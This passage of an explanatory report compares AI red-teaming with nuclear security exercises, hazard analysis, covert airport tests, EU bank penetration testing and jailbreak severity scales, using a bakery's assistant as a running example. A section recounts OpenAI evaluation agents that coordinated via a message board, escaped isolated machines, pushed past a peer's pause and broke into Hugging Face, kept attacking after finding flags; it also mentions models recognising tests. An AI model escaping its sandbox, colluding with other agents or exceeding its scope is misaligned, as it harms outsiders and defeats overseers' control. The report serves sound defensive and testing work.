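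Under the staff paper, the NRC would also no longer treat an ineffective exercise as a violation in itself. A scoring system that the industry is developing would cap how many features of the design basis threat an exercise can combine. The NRC would also stop staging some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, and would check for weaknesses to those tactics through other inspections.

In Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), NRC official Jeremy Groom defended the changes. He said the old labels encouraged both sides to focus on winning instead of learning, and that operators' knowledge of their own plants would make the attacks more realistic. The NRC would still choose the target.

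In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, Lyman (2026), who directs nuclear safety work at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objects to letting operators run their own exercises. He points out that the industry first proposed this around 1998, after mock attackers had won at 27 of the 57 plants tested, and that the former Navy SEAL who led those tests called the idea a rubber stamp. Lyman also doubts that operator-run exercises satisfy the law. He says the NRC provided the attackers in the early programme, but both the GAO's and the NRC's accounts contradict this, so the programme was less independent than he suggests.

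Groom is right that a plant's staff know where it is weak, and so do an AI developer's engineers with their own system. But the operator can share this knowledge without designing the attack. The bakery's engineers could give the testers a list of suspected weaknesses and let them decide which to use.

Removing the labels is a more serious loss. A developer that records only "lessons learned" may be more honest with itself, but its customers can't tell whether the attackers succeeded. A company could publish the result of a failed test without blaming individual staff.

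The definition of failure can also change. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in June, would replace many detailed security requirements with general performance goals. The NRC expects this to save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years and says plants would remain adequately protected. According to Lyman, the proposal would no longer count a meltdown as sabotage if the projected radiation dose to the public stayed within set limits. An AI developer could similarly improve its test results by deciding that extracting a nearly complete recipe no longer counts as a successful attack.

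### Stopping an attack in time

Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, teaches designers of physical protection to calculate a system's effectiveness with a short formula:

*P*(effective) = *P*(interruption) × *P*(neutralisation)

Interruption means that guards reach the attackers before they finish. Neutralisation means that the guards then stop them.

Suppose an intruder has to cross a fence and break through a door to reach a pump. A sensor at the fence detects intruders 80% of the time, and one at the door detects them 50% of the time. The intruder needs six minutes to disable the pump after reaching the fence, or two minutes after reaching the door. If the guards take four minutes to arrive, only an alarm at the fence gives them enough time, so they interrupt the intruder 80% of the time. If they win 90% of the fights, the system stops the intruder 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%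 of the time.

If the guards could arrive in 90 seconds, an alarm at the door would also be early enough. The chance of interruption would rise to 1 − (0.2 × 0.5) = 90%, and the effectiveness to 81%. A better door sensor would have made no difference with the slower guards.

The same calculation works for an AI account whose owner needs time to do harm. Suppose a rival needs 20 answers from the bakery's assistant to piece together its production method and collects one a day. Each day, a monitor has a 10% chance of flagging her account. Staff take five days to review a flag and close the account, so they can interrupt her only if the flag comes in the first 15 days:

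1 − 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 79%

Closing the account neutralises her only if she can't open another one and continue. If closing it neutralises her 30% of the time, the defence is effective 0.79 × 0.3 ≈ 24% of the time. The bakery could raise that figure by responding faster or making it harder to open a new account.

| Time to review a flag | Ban ends the attempt 30% of the time | Ban ends the attempt 80% of the time |
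|---|---|---|
| Five days | 24% | 64% |
| One day | 26% | 69% |

With these numbers, better identity checks help far more than faster review. The formula also gives the red team two things to measure: how long a misuser lasts before a ban, and how often a ban ends the attempt.

When one answer is enough, as with a single recipe, the formula gives a zero chance of interruption, however quickly the staff review flags. The bakery therefore can't rely on bans and has to block the answer itself.

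This probability also describes only one attack. A 99% chance of stopping an attack is valuable to a plant that may never face a serious one. But if 1,000 rivals attack the bakery, a defence that works 99% of the time will fail against about ten of them. If one of the ten publishes her method, the chance of stopping the next attacker could be far lower. An AI developer needs to multiply the chance of failure by the number of attackers and measure how quickly it can repair a weakness after someone publishes it.

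Both probabilities may also depend on the attacker's skill. A professional is more likely than an amateur to avoid the monitor and to have spare accounts. Suppose half the attackers are amateurs, for whom both probabilities are 90%, and half are professionals, for whom both are 10%. Each probability averages 50%, and multiplying the averages gives an effectiveness of 25%, but the defence stops 81% of the amateurs and 1% of the professionals. The bakery should calculate the result separately for each kind of attacker, particularly if professionals would do the most damage.

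Nuclear security planners have little data on real attacks and rely on intelligence about attacks elsewhere and on 33 exercises a year. AI developers' lack of failure data is therefore a weaker objection to borrowing from nuclear security than to borrowing failure rates for pumps and valves. AI testers can collect much more data on whether an attack works, though not on who will try it or what harm will follow.

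### Looking for hazards before attacking

A red team finds only the weaknesses it thinks to look for. Safety engineers use hazard analysis to search a design systematically, and testers could use the results to choose their attacks.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers go through a system part by part and list how each part could fail and what would happen. In a common version, they score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores. If the bakery's output filter misses recipes written in ounces, the team might score that failure 8 for severity, 3 for frequency and 7 for difficulty of detection, which gives 168 out of a possible 1,000.

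The occurrence score is the weakest part of FMEA when there is an attacker. Customers may almost never ask for ounces by accident, but an attacker who discovers that it works will ask for them every time. The bakery should instead score how hard the failure is to find and exploit. FMEA also tends to consider failures one at a time, so it can miss harm that occurs when every part works as designed.

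Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) at MIT to find that kind of harm. It treats safety as a problem of control. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the analysis into four steps: define the losses to prevent, diagram who or what controls each part of the system, identify control actions that could be unsafe, and work out why they might happen.

An action can be unsafe in four ways. For the action "suspend this account", the bakery's analysis might look like this:

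| Way the action can be unsafe | At the bakery |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it's needed | The monitor flags a thief, but the alert goes to an employee who has left |
| Somebody takes it when it does harm | The system suspends a supplier during an urgent delivery |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Staff suspend the account after the thief has the recipe |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The suspension ends after a day, and the thief continues |

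None of these requires a faulty classifier. Each suggests an attack or a check that testing the model alone would leave out, such as raising an alert on a public holiday and timing the response.

Researchers have applied both FMEA and STPA to AI. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani and colleagues (2023) used them on a text-to-image system, from data preparation to use in a product. They found technical, social and ethical hazards, many of which came from interactions between models, users and development teams. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to a published safety argument about controlling an AI agent that might work against its developer. He concluded that STPA can find causes of harm that less structured methods may miss.

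Both are case studies, so they show that the methods identify plausible hazards, but not that companies using them have fewer accidents. STPA also doesn't estimate probabilities. This is partly an advantage, because it doesn't need the failure data that AI developers lack. The bakery can use STPA to decide what to test, but a red team still has to find out whether the attack works.

An analysis also becomes outdated when the system changes. If the bakery lets its assistant issue refunds, the assistant has a new control action, and the team must go through the four questions again.

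### When covert tests don't lead to repairs

Airport screening is an example of testers finding weaknesses that nobody fixes. Government investigators pose as passengers and try to carry banned items through checkpoints. The screeners don't know about the test, so they can't prepare for it the way guards with a year's notice can.

In June 2015 ABC News reported leaked results from the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security. Undercover investigators had gotten mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 tests (96%). The department reassigned the acting head of the Transportation Security Administration, which runs the airport checkpoints, and ordered new training and changes to procedures. In 2017 ABC News reported a failure rate of about 80% in a later round. The published accounts don't give enough detail about either set of tests to tell whether the drop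 was a real improvement.

*Aviation Security* (GAO, 2019) examined what happened to such findings. The TSA had set up a process in 2015 for fixing weaknesses that affected the whole system. Its covert testers submitted nine weaknesses to this process, which had not formally resolved any of them by September 2018. GAO criticised the TSA for having no time frames or milestones for the work.

The NRC had a milder version of this problem. GAO's 2003 review found 72 security violations over two years that the agency had classed as too minor to require a written response or a routine check that they had been fixed. In one, a guard slept on duty for more than half an hour. Inspectors treated this as minor partly because nobody attacked the plant while he was asleep. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it rated a jailbreak as minor because it hadn't seen anyone use it.

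GAO also found that the NRC had no routine way of sharing one plant's problems with the others. Such sharing matters even more for AI, because attackers can often reuse a jailbreak against another company's product, while a hole in one plant's fence doesn't help them get into another plant.

The bakery could reasonably copy the airport tests if it decides beforehand who must repair a weakness and by when. After the repair, the testers should repeat the attack and try variations of it, because a developer can easily block the exact wording that succeeded and leave the weakness in place.

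### Borrowed words

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, argues that AI developers often use her field's terms without its methods. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), she objects to using "safety" to mean that a model follows its designers' intentions or values. Safety engineers use the word to mean preventing harm, and a system that does what its designers intended can still hurt people.

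She also argues that engineers can assess hazards only for a defined use. She recommends an idea from self-driving cars, the operational design domain, which states the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. A car's domain might be dry motorways in daylight. A general-purpose AI model has no defined domain, so a claim that it is "safe" doesn't specify where, for whom or for what use.

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, extend the criticism to decisions about acceptable risk. They say AI companies and some AI safety organisations have replaced established safety methods and terms with poorly defined ones, a practice they call "safety revisionism". They want society rather than developers to decide how much risk is acceptable, through democratic processes, as they say it did for nuclear systems.

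The criticism applies to several of the practices in this section. A developer that chooses for itself which attacker to defend against doesn't have a design basis threat in the NRC's sense, even if it uses the term. Two filters that miss the same attacks provide little defence in depth. Testing with a fixed list of prompts, even if it is called "red-teaming", has little in common with a mock assault that Special Operations advisers helped to plan.

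Some recent work addresses much of Khlaaf's criticism. Clymer and colleagues' example safety case states its assumptions, and Mylius applies a safety-engineering method instead of only using its vocabulary. But the developer in the safety case still chooses its own threshold, so the objection about who decides what risk is acceptable remains.

People already use general-purpose models for purposes that nobody listed in advance, so refusing to assess them until someone has defined every use would leave them untested. A developer can instead assess each deployment separately, as GovAI proposes, and state that its conclusions don't extend to other deployments.

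This is easier for the bakery than for the company that supplies its model. The bakery knows its assistant should answer customers, read invoices and place orders, so it can write down those limits, analyse the hazards within them, and have testers check whether the assistant stays inside them.

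## What can AI testers take from penetration testing of banks and networks?

The law requires the most important banks in the EU to have attackers try to break into their working computer systems at least once every three years. These tests resemble attacks on AI products more closely than a mock assault on a nuclear plant does, because the attackers can work remotely and the defenders don't know a test is under way.

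The law is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Its term for the exercise is "threat-led penetration test", but in computer security it is called a red-team exercise, because the attackers pursue a goal by any permitted route. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contains the binding details. The *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), where TIBER stands for "threat intelligence-based ethical red teaming", is the European Central Bank's handbook for running such tests. The Commission based its rules on the handbook's method.

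By default, the rules require tests of clearing houses, the largest exchanges and insurers, banks whose failure could damage the financial system, and payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. An authority can exempt an institution whose risks don't justify a test. An AI regulator could similarly exempt a bakery but require a full test of a company that supplies its model to thousands of businesses.

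### The people involved

| Role | At a bank | At the bakery |
|---|---|---|
| Control team | A few employees who know about the test, manage it and can stop it | The owner and the head of security |
| Blue team | The defenders, including suppliers' staff, who don't know about the test | Staff who review flagged accounts |
| Threat intelligence provider | An outside firm that studies who might attack and how | Somebody who reads jailbreak forums and looks for stolen recipes on sale |
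| Testers | The people who carry out the attack | People with ordinary customer accounts |
| Test managers | Officials who approve the plans and check that everyone follows the rules | Nobody, unless a regulator or industry body takes the job |

The Commission requires an outside team testing a bank to have a manager with at least five years' experience in penetration testing and red-teaming, two more people with at least two years each, and five references. Few people could meet an AI version of this rule, because AI red-teaming became common only after November 2022. In exceptional cases, the Commission lets a bank hire less experienced testers if the bank takes measures to reduce the extra risk. An AI rule would need the same exception for some years.

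### From notification to attestation

1. Preparation takes up to six months. The authority notifies the bank, which submits a project plan and a code name within three months. The bank then lists the functions whose failure would seriously harm it, such as processing payments, and the systems behind them. The ECB considers ten functions an adequate maximum. For each system, the control team sets at least one "flag", an objective for the testers to reach, such as gaining the ability to change a payment. The bank's board approves the scope.
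2. Threat intelligence takes four to six weeks. The outside provider studies the bank's exposed points and its likely attackers, then proposes scenarios. The head of the control team chooses at least three.
3. The testers spend two to three weeks turning the scenarios into an attack plan, which the control team and the authority must approve.
4. The attack lasts at least 12 weeks and targets live systems. The testers report to the control team and the test managers at least once a week.
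5. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the testers and the defenders replay it together. The testers deliver their report in the first four weeks, and the defenders match it against their own records. The two teams also explore attacks that the testers had no chance to try. This joint work is called purple teaming, because it mixes red and blue.
6. The bank writes a repair plan within eight weeks of hearing that the authority has accepted both teams' reports. For each weakness, the plan gives the root cause, the repair, its priority and expected completion, who is responsible, and the risk of doing nothing.
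7. The authority issues an attestation, a document confirming that the bank carried out the test according to the rules.

A bank that uses all the available time takes 14 to 15 months, not counting the authority's assessment of the reports. The attack takes less than a fifth of that time.

An assistant that changes every month would go through 14 versions during one such test, so AI developers can't copy the timetable. They could still prepare the contracts, the contact list and the scenarios once a year, then use them for shorter attacks after each important change.

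### What carries over to AI

A bank test starts with the likely attackers and uses techniques that suit them, whereas many AI tests start with a list of attack techniques, such as the 67 used for FAR.AI's leaderboard. At the bakery, an intelligence provider could study the accounts the company has banned and work out what the dismissed head of IT still knows.

The ECB also requires the scenarios to cover service outages, data tampering, and information leaks. The bakery's testers might concentrate on leaks of the recipe and forget that an attacker could also change the orders or shut down the assistant the week before Christmas.

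At most one of the scenarios chosen for a bank's penetration test may involve an attack that threat intelligence doesn't support. This limit keeps tests realistic, but attacks on AI change so quickly that AI testers should probably spend more of their time on methods nobody has used yet.

The Commission wants the tests to be secret because staff who know about a test are more alert than usual. AI models can also recognise a test, as GPT-5.5 often seemed to. But an attack through ordinary accounts on the live product would give them fewer clues than an artificial scenario.

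#### Help for testers who get stuck

Bank testers who can't get any further may receive a "leg-up", such as a login or information about the internal network. The ECB allows this because real attackers may have months to prepare and can ignore the law, while testers have limited time and must obey it. The control team records each leg-up so that readers of the report know which parts of the attack needed help.

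Suppose an attacker at the bakery must get past identity checks, then the filters, then the staff who look for abuse, and the testers have a 50% chance of beating each defence in the time available. They will reach the staff in only 25% of tests, and the rest will provide no information about how the staff respond. If the control team gives stuck testers an account and later a working jailbreak, every test will include all three defences.

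The ECB advises against leg-ups that turn off a security control or hand over the flag. The bakery could therefore give its testers a jailbreak but shouldn't switch off the filter for them. This is sensible because without the filter they would be attacking a different product.

#### Replay

Suppose the testers steal the recipe over two weeks. During the replay, the defenders' records show that the monitor flagged the account on the third day, but an employee dismissed the alert as a false alarm. The bakery should therefore change how its staff handle alerts before it spends money on a better monitor. The testers couldn't have discovered the dismissed alert alone, because they saw only that nobody stopped them.

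#### What the attestation proves

According to the ECB, a test doesn't end in a "pass or fail". The attestation includes the dates of the test, which functions were in scope, which ones the testers didn't attack, and whether the bank used its own staff as testers. It need not include whether the testers reached any flags, so a bank where they reached every flag can receive the same kind of attestation as one where they reached none.

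A company can satisfy a rule that merely requires "red-teaming" by running a benchmark overnight. An AI attestation of this kind would still solve that problem, because customers would know that skilled people had attacked the product for a stated time. They would also need to know the result, at least in general terms, since the attestation alone gives them no reason to think the product is secure.

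### Should AI red teams join cyber red teams?

AI red-teamers and cyber red-teamers have mostly worked separately. Sinha and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, use an earlier review to compare 99 papers on AI red-teaming with 69 on cyber red-teaming. All of the AI papers but none of the cyber papers described attacks on an AI component. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, in which the testers and the system's owner agree on goals and limits, or a scanning stage, in which testers search the system for ways in.

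These counts cover only published research, so they don't prove that testers never take these steps. Someone who attacks a chatbot through its text box also has little to scan. The lack of a pre-engagement stage is more worrying, because that is when a team normally agrees on what it must not touch and when it must stop. Practice may be less divided than the papers are, since Microsoft's red team found both AI weaknesses and ordinary software flaws in the products it attacked.

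Sinha and colleagues want cyber red teams to add AI specialists, or AI red teams to add security specialists. Their main argument is that attackers use the easiest way in, whether a jailbreak or an outdated program. Cybersecurity also has written rules for tests, procedures for disclosing flaws, and large collections of shared tools. It has already adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected devices, and they expect that extending it to AI would take fewer resources than starting over.

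Sinha and colleagues also describe the opposing view, held by some researchers, that AI differs in kind from other software and needs its own disclosure centres and bounty programmes. These researchers fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing rapidly. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers ignore the distinction between AI and other software. They add that safe components can combine into an unsafe system, and that the right controls can keep a system secure even if it contains insecure components.

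That reply is a good argument for attacking the whole system with a mixed team, but a weaker one for handling every finding through the same institutions. Cyber red-teaming mostly concerns harm to the organisation under test, while a jailbreak that gives away weapon-making instructions harms other people. A security engineer can find that jailbreak but may need a virologist to judge how dangerous the answer is. Sinha and colleagues recommend consulting such experts, so a reasonable compromise is to combine the attack teams and keep specialists to judge the harm. Their position paper reports no trial of a merged team.

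#### Flaws that nobody can patch

Many AI weaknesses have no known fix, whereas engineers can often repair ordinary software with a small change to the code. Researchers have studied adversarial examples (inputs altered to make image classifiers fail) for over a decade and have made little progress against them.

Some cybersecurity flaws can't be patched either. Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors, has no general fix. The protocol that directs traffic between the internet's networks is also insecure, but too many systems depend on it for engineers to replace it. In such cases, engineers block known attacks, make new ones harder to carry out, and add other layers of protection.

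A bank-style repair plan would need some adjustment for flaws like these. The bakery can promise to update an old program by Friday, but not to eliminate jailbreaks. It could aim to raise the time a skilled tester needs to find one from seven hours to 40, and set a date for a new test. Sinha and colleagues also recommend designs that stay secure when the model fails. If the assistant doesn't need the biscuit recipe to do its job, the bakery can remove it from the assistant's files so that no jailbreak can extract it.

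#### The case for ordinary software testing

Spring and Bawa, in *AI Red Teaming*, a post for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, place the practice within a larger family. They define AI red-teaming as third-party evaluation of safety and security, and treat it as one part of the testing that developers have applied to software for more than four decades. They reject three supposed differences between AI and other software:

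- Safety is not a new concern. In the 1980s, faulty software in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths.
- Other software also has to work in unfamiliar conditions. Automatic braking must cope with slippery roads and unexpected pedestrians.
- Other software can also be unpredictable. The Therac-25 fault depended on the order in which operations happened to run, which made it hard to reproduce.

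The first two points are convincing. The third claims too much, because Spring and Bawa also rely on Rice's theorem, a result in computer science. The theorem implies that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will behave in a given way. That makes programs hard to analyse, but not random. Engineers can usually trace a software fault to particular lines of code, even if it takes a long time, whereas an AI model has no line of code that causes a particular wrong answer.

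Spring and Bawa accept that AI needs different tools, but they advise against setting up a separate testing process. This advice suits a small company like the bakery well, because it needs one person responsible for all its tests and one list of flaws, whether in the model or the accounting program.

### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement set out in writing a test's targets, permitted methods, stop conditions and the people to call. In a bank test, testers may not destroy equipment without permission, change data in an uncontrolled way, deliberately interrupt a critical function, attack systems outside the scope or disclose the results without authorisation. The ECB adds that contracts should forbid blackmail and threatening or bribing employees. The control team can halt the test at any time.

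In case the defenders notice the attack, the ECB also recommends that the control team include someone at the top of the chain through which staff report incidents. That person can stop a report from reaching the police while letting the defenders respond as they normally would. At the end of the test, the testers must remove any malicious software they installed and tell the bank which accounts they compromised.

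A test can harm outsiders if the rules don't cover them. Suppose the bakery's testers hide an instruction in an invoice, and the assistant orders a thousand sacks of flour from a real mill. The mill may have loaded the lorry before anyone explains that the order was part of a test. The testers should use a fictitious supplier or get the mill's agreement beforehand.

The bakery also needs written permission from the company that supplies its model. Sinha and colleagues note that leading AI providers' usage policies often don't protect researchers who test in good faith. If the supplier mistakes the test for abuse, it may suspend the bakery's account, and the assistant would then stop working for every customer.

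### When OpenAI's agents left the test

Human testers can read the rules, and their employers must carry insurance against misconduct. AI agents can also carry out attacks, but a contract doesn't bind them. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a July 2026 test of how well several OpenAI models could exploit software flaws. Each agent had to attack a given piece of software and retrieve a hidden flag. The agents were supposed to stay on isolated virtual computers with no internet access, but they communicated with one another, got online and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The main model involved was an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

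| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent gets unintended access to the internet |
| Late May | An internal team observes messages and forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload a shared internal service, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | After repairs, agents are communicating and online again |
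| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert prompts an investigation, and OpenAI begins stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |

OpenAI stopped the evaluation 54 days after an agent had first got online and eight days after the break-in began.

#### Isolation

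The virtual computers were separate, but they shared an internal service that had its own internet connection. This was a common-cause failure, since one weak point undid the isolation of many agents. Before a test, somebody should attack the isolation, starting with whatever the machines share.

AISI's earlier exercise on two simulated networks suggested that telling agents what is out of scope isn't enough either. In the OpenAI case, one agent reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Written limits are still useful because they define what counts as a violation, but a test of capable agents also needs technical barriers.

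This matters more when there are many runs. OpenAI's evaluation had 898 tasks. If one run in 1,000 leaves its scope and the runs are independent, running every task once has a 59% chance of producing at least one violation. The July runs weren't independent, because agents shared their discoveries, so one violation could quickly lead to others.

#### Supervision

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs. The leaders who handled the July incident didn't know about the message board another team had noticed in May. They treated the overloaded service as a security problem, repaired it and let the evaluations resume without understanding what the agents had been doing.

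A control team could have connected these events, because its job is to receive every report about the test. But the weekly reports of a bank test would have been too slow, because the agents spread through much of Hugging Face's infrastructure in about two days. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds takes more than 60,000 in a week, so software has to monitor the agents continuously and stop them without waiting for a person.

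OpenAI had such software. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the guardrails it uses in production would have detected the incident as unsafe. It had reduced the safeguards to measure the models' full ability. That is a good reason to stop safeguards from refusing the task, but not to stop watching where the agents go, because a monitor can alert the control team without interfering with the measurement.

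#### When to stop

Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky methods as they used more computation. Many were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the flag, because they believed that the scoring also checked how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

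Evaluators need some very hard tasks to detect progress, so removing all 198 would make the test less useful. They can instead limit the time spent on each task, let an agent report that it has failed, and state clearly what counts as finished.

#### Knowing whom to call

The software developer Willison (2026) describes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* how OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible for the attack. OpenAI made the discovery when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. If testers keep a record of the addresses and accounts their agents use, they can answer within minutes when a victim asks whether an attack is theirs.

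#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI quarantined the research model and delayed its most advanced training runs. It announced stricter isolation, less internet access, regular automated security tests, more monitoring of models' reasoning and a central process for handling incidents. It also promised to train the models to be less likely to cheat or to cooperate in unauthorised ways.

These measures address the failures OpenAI described, but announcing them doesn't show that they work. Outside evidence about the incident is also incomplete. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked its two independent investigators, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the warning signs in May and most of the time between the break-in and its detection.

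### A checklist for a live test

Before the test:

1. Write down the attacker, the scenarios and the objective that ends each one.
2. List every system in scope, and treat everything else as forbidden.
3. Get written permission from the owner and from any supplier whose systems the test will touch.
4. Appoint a small control team, and make sure that someone with the power to stop the test is available at all hours.
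5. Replace real secrets, customers and suppliers with decoys where possible, and check that the backups work.
6. If AI agents will take part, block their access to everything out of scope, and have people attack those barriers first.
7. Collect emergency contacts for suppliers and for outsiders whom a mistake could affect.

During the test:

8. Record every action, with its time and the account that took it.
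9. Send all alerts about the test to the control team, including those that seem minor.
10. Stop AI agents automatically when they try to leave the scope, and don't restart them until somebody can explain what happened.
11. Give each task a time limit and a way to give up.
12. Record any help that the testers receive.
13. Repair a critical weakness immediately, even if this spoils part of the test.

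After the test:

14. Close the test accounts, change any exposed passwords and remove the testers' software.
15. Tell the defenders, and replay the attack with them.
16. Give every repair an owner and a deadline, then repeat the attack with variations.

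## How are findings reported, graded and fixed?

After a test, the bakery's owner must decide whether to leave the assistant running, the company that supplies the model must repair it, and customers may want to know whether their orders are safe. None of them watched the test, so they rely on the testers' written report.

### What a usable report contains

Readers need seven pieces of information to interpret a result. After a test in which nobody got the recipe, the bakery's testers could write:

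| Item | Entry in the bakery's report |
|---|---|
| Claim | A rival with no inside knowledge can't get the biscuit recipe from the assistant |
| Configuration | The version of 3 March, with both filters and account bans on |
| Access | Ordinary customer accounts, with no view of the filters' settings |
| Effort | Two experienced testers, 40 hours each, 50 accounts between them, 250 conversations |
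| Success rule | Every ingredient, with each quantity within 5% |
| Result and uncertainty | No successes; if the conversations were independent, up to 1.2% of similar ones could still succeed |
| Withheld | The wording of the two closest attempts, until the supplier has updated the filters |

The last item, withheld material, is the easiest to abuse. Testers have good reason to keep a working jailbreak or a dangerous answer private, but a company can also describe an embarrassing result as too dangerous to publish. Testers can limit this abuse by stating what kind of material they left out, who has seen it and when they will reconsider publishing it. They can nearly always publish the number of successes, the type of harm and how far the fix has progressed without helping an attacker.

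The UK AI Security Institute's template gives developers standard questions to answer, but the accounts published in 2026 vary a lot. FAR.AI's ranking covers most of the questions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports the cost of reliably jailbreaking each of four models under identical conditions. The accompanying method paper gives the number of attacks, the success rule and the judge's error rates, and FAR.AI discloses that it withheld some attacks. The ranking is least complete on configuration, because an outsider who tests a commercial product can give its name and the date but can't see which version of each filter was running.

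Gray Swan says it publishes every result from its tracker, which prevents it from dropping inconvenient ones. It keeps the test requests private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the requests are fair. The tracker's front page shows a single percentage for each test, without a margin of error.

When the UK institute reported on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks, it disclosed that it had switched off the cyber classifiers and that the model may have recognised the simulation. These are the two facts readers most need to interpret the result.

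Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives much less detail. The post announced the return to sale of Claude Fable 5, which the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw over a jailbreak. It says a new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but doesn't give the number of attempts, how much they varied or what counted as blocked. The number matters because if one of 100 attempts got through, the true rate could be nearly 5%, while 100 of 10,000 would make a rate above 1.2% very unlikely. The post also says that researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, agreed that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong", but it gives no figures from their tests. These omissions matter because the post was public evidence for returning a powerful model to the market, even if an announcement needn't be a technical paper.

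### How companies score software flaws

A developer with several reported flaws has to decide which to fix first. For ordinary software, companies often use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains it. An analyst answers fixed questions, such as whether an attacker needs a login or whether a victim has to click on something, and a calculator turns the answers into a score.

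A CVSS score summarises expert judgement. According to CISO2CISO's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the designers of version 4.0 sorted about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups and used experts' comparisons of the groups to rank them from least to most severe. Experts then helped set the boundaries between bands such as "high" (7.0 to 8.9) and "critical" (9.0 to 10.0), and the designers spread the groups over the scores in each band. A flaw that scores 8 is therefore more severe than one that scores 4, but not necessarily twice as severe.

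The Log4Shell flaw became known in December 2021 in Log4j, a tool that Java applications around the world use to record their activity (Beraud, 2024). According to CloudSEK's *What is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)?* (2026), it received the maximum CVSS score of 10 because attackers could run their own code on a victim's computer without logging in, and they quickly began to do so.

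A severity score doesn't measure how urgent a repair is. A flaw rated 9.8 in the bakery's old accounting program may matter little if the computer is never online, while criminals may already be exploiting a flaw rated 6.5 on the bakery's website. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) cites research that found choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced CVSS-based federal repair rules with a decision method that accounts for more of the circumstances. Another system, EPSS, estimates the chance that somebody will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber reports that using EPSS can reduce risk as much as a CVSS-based strategy with an eighth of the repair work.

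### Anthropic's scale for jailbreaks

In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a similar system for jailbreaks, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It developed the draft with partners in Project Glasswing, its programme that gives selected organisations its most capable cyber models for defensive work. A grader scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
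| Capability gain | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | The output is at expert level, or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | Anyone can find it online |

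The first axis, capability gain, depends on how much hacking skill the jailbreak replaces, while the third, ease of weaponisation, depends on how much skill with AI models the jailbreak requires. If a jailbroken model produces ten possible attacks and only a hacker could tell which one works, the capability gain is lower.

The grader adds up the four scores to get one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain score is zero, the grader stops and assigns CJS-0.

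Graders may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak revealed a serious unknown flaw in widely used software, if no repair was likely soon, or if combining the jailbreak with another made it more dangerous. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many hacking tasks is CJS-4, while one that yields a harmless exercise from common tutorials is CJS-0.

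Anthropic also uses Log4Shell to show how a rating changes over time. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and it had found Log4Shell when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. The same finding today would give no capability gain, because every scanner already detects the flaw, so the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0. Log4Shell still has a CVSS score of 10, because CVSS rates the flaw, while the CJS scale rates the extra help an attacker gets.

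### How well does the scale work?

The shifting baseline makes sense when one developer is deciding what to repair first, but it works less well for an industry. Suppose ten companies' models can all be jailbroken into doing the same dangerous task, which no other tool can do. Each company could rate its own jailbreak CJS-0 because the other nine models can be made to do the same task, so none would have an urgent reason to act. Even one developer's poor safeguards could lower the rating of everyone else's jailbreaks. Graders could prevent this by leaving other jailbroken models out of the baseline and counting only what attackers can get without defeating a safeguard.

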